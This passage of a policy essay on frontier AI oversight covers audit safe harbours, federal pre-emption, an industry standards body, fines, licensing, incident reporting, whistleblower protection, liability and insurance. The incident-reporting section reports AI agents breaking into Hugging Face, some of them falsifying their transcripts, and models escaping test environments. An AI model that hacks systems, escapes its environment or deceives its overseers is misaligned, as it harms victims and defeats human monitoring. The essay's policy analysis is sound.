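The presumption was a much smaller benefit than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. It returned in January 2026 with a plan for a state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), but legislators dropped that too.

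The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an existing state agency to develop a system for designating IVOs by 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law avoids the dangers of immunity but gives companies little reason to volunteer, apart from reassuring customers or helping their case before a jury.

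### How a safe harbour changes an audit

A safe harbour makes an audit valuable to a company as legal protection as well as a source of information. Without a safe harbour, an audited company still pays for the harm its carelessness causes.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage through its developer's carelessness. The developer would pay an average of $20 million a year in damages. A $5 million safeguard that halves the risk would save it $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If a certificate gives the developer complete immunity, the safeguard saves it nothing in damages. The developer might still buy it to protect its reputation, but otherwise only the certifier can make it do so. The developer therefore has less reason to fix any danger that the certifier overlooks.

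The certificate would be worth up to $20 million a year to this developer, far more than most audits cost. Certifiers would face great pressure to grant it, and a developer that failed with one could try another. The Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. It also expected a "check-the-box" approach, in which companies that use a certified model avoid looking for new dangers because they would lose their protection only for intentional misconduct.

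Supporters reply, reasonably, that few companies will submit to a demanding voluntary audit without getting something in return. In a letter quoted by the committee, a group of academics and civil society experts argued that government agencies can't forecast how AI will develop. They thought independent experts could set strong standards, adapt them quickly and still answer to the government. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, supports the same approach at federal level. It had an interest in the California outcome, because it hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified.

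Technology trade groups opposed the bill because it gave industry too little say in the private bodies, while consumer groups objected to privatising regulation at all. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company didn't need immunity to benefit from a good audit, since courts can already treat compliance with sound standards as evidence of care. The final law comes close to that position, which seems the safest of the three because a jury can judge how much credit each audit deserves.

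### Audits in exchange for state law

Members of Congress have offered AI developers relief from state rules in exchange for accepting audits. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to check whether they comply and whether their measures are adequate. For three years, the law would also override, or *pre-empt*, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models.

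Companies understandably want one set of rules. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing and a single American system. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the first federal blueprint for independent verification. The act would also displace state rules on frontier audits. OpenAI's chief of global affairs backed the act's audit provisions in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

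Critics fear that the public would lose more than it gained. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. The second claim is overstated, because the draft expressly preserves general laws, the right to sue under common law, and state rules on how people use AI. The objection to a federal ceiling is stronger, because states have been quicker than Congress to regulate frontier developers, and Illinois already requires audits.

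Timing makes the exchange riskier. If licensing and hiring IVOs took as long as the FRONTIER Act allows, the first assessment might arrive more than two years into a three-year ban on state laws. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state rules lapse only once licensed IVOs have started work.

The draft would also make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Without some protection, a small auditor might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the rating agencies had similar protection before 2008. A cap on damages, or immunity only for auditors who could show they had been careful, would leave auditors with more to lose from a lax assessment than full immunity would.

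The draft's opponents objected for different reasons. NetChoice, a technology trade group, thought the audits were aggressive enough to put trade secrets at risk. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that any of the draft's measures would work without federal staff to enforce them.

### The industry's own watchdog

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

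The head of Google DeepMind proposed an equivalent body for AI in July (Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being sold in the US. The body would have independent experts on its board and federal oversight, though industry would probably provide most of its funding. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

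By September the plan no longer included a government role. A draft White House order had reportedly failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body themselves by early 2027. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

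The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its rules.

FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business, and the SEC can reject FINRA's rules if they are too weak. An AI developer that failed the new body's tests could apparently resign and release its model the next day. Competitors that agree to delay their products could also violate antitrust law, which makes a purely private slowdown hard to organise.

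Independence would also be difficult. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article by 李, says the working group had discussed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the post, she would advise a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might want its certification. The article also reports fears that the largest companies could write standards that keep out rivals, especially developers of open models.

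Some of this is manageable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making private regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for frontier developers off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. But those rules wouldn't solve the problem Hadfield and Clark started with. A body founded by the companies and answerable to no government would still leave private firms to decide how much risk the public should bear.

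ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a public regulator set the standards, with advice from industry and independent researchers, and never lower them. That would prevent a race to the bottom, but it could make mistakes permanent. If a regulator had turned Fable 5's original biology restrictions into a minimum standard, Anthropic couldn't have loosened them when they proved too broad. A regulator with the power to correct its own standards could still leave most of the testing to private auditors, as OSHA does with electrical equipment.

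## Which other governance tools do practitioners want, and why?

Most AI auditors want laws that require audits, but many report that companies ignore the findings. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) describe ten interviews and a survey of 152 people. Only 56 of those surveyed had worked on an audit, and most of the others were researchers or campaigners. Eighty percent of the auditors reported that a company had not made changes they recommended to an AI system.

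### What auditors lack

The survey also asked auditors what they needed but couldn't get. The last column of the table adds the governance tool that seems most likely to meet each need.

| What the auditor lacked | Share of 43 auditors | Tool that might help |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems by a set date | 65% | Penalties and liability |
| Power to require changes before release | 53% | Licensing |
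| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% | Licensing, or an insurer's conditions |
| Reports of harm after release | 42% | Incident reporting |
| Freedom to publish the audit | 37% | Disclosure rules |

Respondents ranked compulsory audits first among 13 possible legal reforms, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system is making decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harmful incidents. Accreditation of auditors and certification of AI systems were among the bottom three, although some recent bills depend on licensed auditors.

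The respondents mostly knew about systems for hiring, credit and social media, so they might answer differently about frontier models. Auditors also have an obvious reason to prefer rules for companies over rules for themselves. But some had a better reason to object, including Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm and worried that laws would define an audit too narrowly. New York's hiring law later more or less did so.

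Another auditor, Desai (2026), is more concerned about who audits the AI auditors, and in *Schellman CEO* sees a "giant loophole" in the White House's voluntary deal with AI companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would presumably gain from a rule limiting such work to accredited firms.

Like the audits themselves, software for auditors offers plenty of help with measuring a model but very little with getting anyone to act on the results. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) classified 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build tools for it. They counted 184 tools for setting or managing standards and 116 for measuring performance. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 supported campaigns for change, and two helped explain results to the public.

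The researchers found their interviewees largely through their own professional networks. The interviewees often had trouble getting access at all. One said that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A university researcher found that officials often didn't reply to questions, and suggested insurance and liability as other ways to make companies engage.

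Reports from research institutes reach similar conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, which includes auditing, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Groves's *Code & conduct* (2024), which draws on interviews about New York's hiring law, calls audits necessary but not sufficient. CDT identifies eight conditions for effective outside assessment and notes that experts disagree about what the main risks are and how they would arise.

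The most recent statement from practitioners is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that now has more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess, to investigate serious incidents as well as models, and to be free to explain publicly where they disagree with one another. People who sign a letter already agree with it, so the signatures can't show how widely evaluators share these views.

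### Could companies assess themselves?

Developers generally see outside assessment as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum, their trade body, thinks internal teams should do most assessments and outsiders should contribute where appropriate.

In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors reported lacking necessary data or technical access, while no in-house auditors did. An in-house team can also start work months before release and take problems directly to the engineers responsible.

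But in-house auditors answer to company management. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that company lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". An audit lead at a social media company said that risk and compliance was the safest place for the team but also the worst, because everybody hated working with risk and compliance. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure.

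Developers should test their own models, and will usually do it faster than anyone else. But self-testing runs into trouble when a team finds a problem that would be expensive to fix.

### When a fine costs less than obeying

The following figures are only an illustration. A company expects to make $100 million from a release that would break a safety rule, and nothing if it obeys. The regulator has a 30% chance of detecting the violation, and would fine the company $1 million a day for 30 days. The expected cost of breaking the rule is:

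0.3 × 30 × $1 million = $9 million

On average, the company comes out $91 million ahead. Better audits would make detection more likely, but even if detection were certain, a $30 million fine wouldn't cancel out a $100 million gain. If the chance of detection stayed at 30%, the fine would have to exceed $333 million to outweigh the gain on average.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and many executives wouldn't knowingly break a safety law even if doing so were profitable. The gain from breaking the law may also be smaller. If obeying only delayed the release by a month, at a cost of $8 million, an expected fine of $9 million would be just enough to deter the company. But the FRONTIER Act caps fines for most violations at $1 million a day, and Illinois's fines are much lower.

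Groves warns that companies may treat weak penalties as a "cost of doing business", or wait to see whether anyone enforces the law before they comply. Groves recommends substantial penalties, and regulators with enough staff and the power to inspect companies they suspect. Larger fines alone would not change the 30% chance of detection.

### The power to stop a release

A regulator that can order a model off the market can take away the revenue as well as impose a fine. In the example, if the regulator found the violation and withdrew the model before it earned anything, the company would also lose the $100 million. But with a 30% chance of detection, the company would still expect to gain $61 million (0.7 × $100 million − $9 million).

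Licensing avoids this problem because the company can't release the model until it has shown that the model meets the standard. The company no longer gains when the regulator fails to notice a violation, although it can still try to deceive the people who check its application.

California nearly gained a stronger version of this power. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments and created a dedicated regulatory board. SB 53, which was signed into law, relies on disclosure instead. According to ARI, the governor who signed it said it "does a little, not enough".

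The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the narrower law is better because disclosure and incident reports let California base rules on demonstrated risks, while requiring approval before release would restrict companies because of hypothetical ones. That worry is reasonable given how unreliable the tests are now.

Suppose developers apply for licences for 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and a test blocks 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. On average it blocks 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four in five of the blocked models are safe.

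Licensing could still be worthwhile. If each mistaken refusal costs $200 million and each dangerous release would cause $10 billion in harm, the regulator prevents $18 billion in harm at a cost of about $2 billion. If a dangerous release would cause only $500 million in harm, the regulator prevents $900 million at the same cost. Licensing therefore makes most sense for rare and very severe harms, and much less sense for minor ones such as occasional rude replies from a chatbot.

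Release licences also don't cover models that stay inside the company. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Covering such models would mean applying the rules to internal use and large-scale testing, where delays would be more disruptive and officials would have to see more of the company's work.

### Why didn't the break-in count as an incident?

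Incident reports let officials learn about failures that no auditor thought to test for. They can also reveal patterns across developers. If five developers each see a model get out of a test environment once, each may blame bad luck, but an official who reads all five reports would suspect a common cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, recommended a reporting system partly so that policy could be based on observed harms.

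California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. CSIS found that the EU's code of practice also sets deadlines by severity, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

An analysis for the California Assembly sets out what counts as a critical safety incident. In simplified form, the law covers four kinds:

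- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger this duty. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, but nobody died and the damage was far from catastrophic. The deception category comes closest, because some agents falsified their transcripts. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, since OpenAI had designed the exercises to test hacking rather than deception. But the state would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and a company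 that wanted to stay quiet would have had a good case for not reporting.

This is a serious flaw because near misses are often the best source of warnings. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls in American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious AI incidents, which they expect to become more frequent.

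A very broad definition of a reportable incident, by contrast, would give officials too many reports to review. If the law had required a report for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged in its search for hacking incidents, officials would have struggled to find the four serious ones. It might be better to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, however little damage it does.

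Companies can also only report what they notice, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap. Ojewale and colleagues note that these databases often depend on second-hand accounts and may not examine causes in depth. Several of their interviewees wanted companies to disclose past audit results and which AI systems they use, so that outsiders would know where to look.

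Other developers may learn little from California's reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the emergency office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but a developer whose model shares a reported flaw might not hear about it for a year. The emergency office could send other developers a technical warning within days without naming the company that reported the flaw.

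### Protecting people who speak up

An employee can report what a company would rather leave out. For example, anyone who had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report could have revealed that it was less definite than the public one. Outsiders instead had to wait for METR's review to learn this.

Speaking up can cost employees money. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out.

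SB 53 bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from disclosing catastrophic dangers, and forbids companies from retaliating against those who do. CSIS found similar protections in most of the frameworks it compared, though not in New York's RAISE Act or the voluntary commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul.

The weak point in California's law is that it protects only "covered" employees, meaning those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who comes across a problem may not qualify, and neither may a contractor. Covered employees must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Someone worried that a report is merely misleading would need to ask a lawyer whether the law protects them.

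Protection also doesn't give whistleblowers an income. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same percentage of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may be much less than an engineer's stock in the company is worth. Rewards might also attract weak complaints, so an agency would need staff who could distinguish real dangers from workplace disputes.

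Outside researchers need legal protection too. Someone who tests a company's product without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, remained a legal risk for this kind of work despite a helpful court ruling. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. These would protect the people looking for faults, unlike the safe harbour in California's original SB 813, which would have protected the developer. The protection would need limits, because a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher.

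### What can a lawsuit do?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A company can evidently be sued over an incident it had no duty to report.

The case could also show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which METR's investigation didn't cover. Unlike METR, the state doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation, because it can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath.

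Liability can also reach harms that frontier laws don't cover. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over chatbot harms, most of which would not count as catastrophic. Because companies have to pay for the damage if they lose, they have a reason to prevent harm even where no regulator has written a rule.

But courts are slow. California sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. It can also be hard to prove who caused the harm. A hospital hit by ransomware probably doesn't know which model the criminals used, and if it finds out, the developer will blame the criminals. The law on this is unsettled. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that federal agencies work out how existing liability rules apply to AI and where they need additions.

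A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer with $400 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $4 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. If a $10 million safeguard would remove the risk, it would cost less than the expected harm it prevents, but the developer would save money on average by not buying it.

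Liability can discourage audits. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams think they are safer from legal inquiry if they don't know how much their models discriminate. This is a good argument for combining liability with compulsory audits. The audit stops a company from choosing not to know, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act on what the auditor finds.

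### Would insurers do the inspecting?

Insurance can turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer could similarly demand an audit, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover a developer that ignored the findings. An auditor working for the insurer would also have less reason to please the developer than one the developer hired.

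Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but AI insurers have no comparable record for the worst risks. If the chance of a $500 million claim is 0.1% a year, the insurer needs about $500,000 a year to cover it, but if the chance is 2%, it needs $10 million. An insurer that can't tell which figure is right may charge everyone too much or exclude AI from its policies.

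Claims may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of it. If the losses are independent, claims will average about $10 million a year and usually fall between $4 million and $16 million. But if a single flaw would hit every customer at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve to avoid bankruptcy.

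Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required the operators of large American nuclear reactors to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which is now worth about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A similar pool might suit frontier AI, where there are also few companies and an accident could be enormous. But the Act caps the industry's liability, so the public could have to bear any loss above the cap.

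### Should government run its own tests?

Many of these tools require officials who can judge technical evidence for themselves. Licensing officials have to know whether a test is any good, and someone has to decide which incident reports are urgent. Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified information about weapons that most private auditors aren't allowed to see.

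The American testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), is poorly equipped for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for at most ten of the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues class as AAL-2.

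The centre also has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The former officials spoke anonymously and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so their account is less certain than the small budget or the missing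 reports. Still, a company can't easily rebut suspicions of political favour if the testers no longer publish their results.

A stronger public tester could do for AI what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for cars, which is to run crash tests, publish the results and set binding national standards. In September, President Trump instead asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply.

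Congress could give CAISSI's director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its findings with narrow exceptions for security, and fund it for several years at a time. These measures would make it harder for a president to suppress a report quietly, though the centre would still be open to pressure. Private audits may need the same protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISSI, would decide which auditors get or lose a licence.
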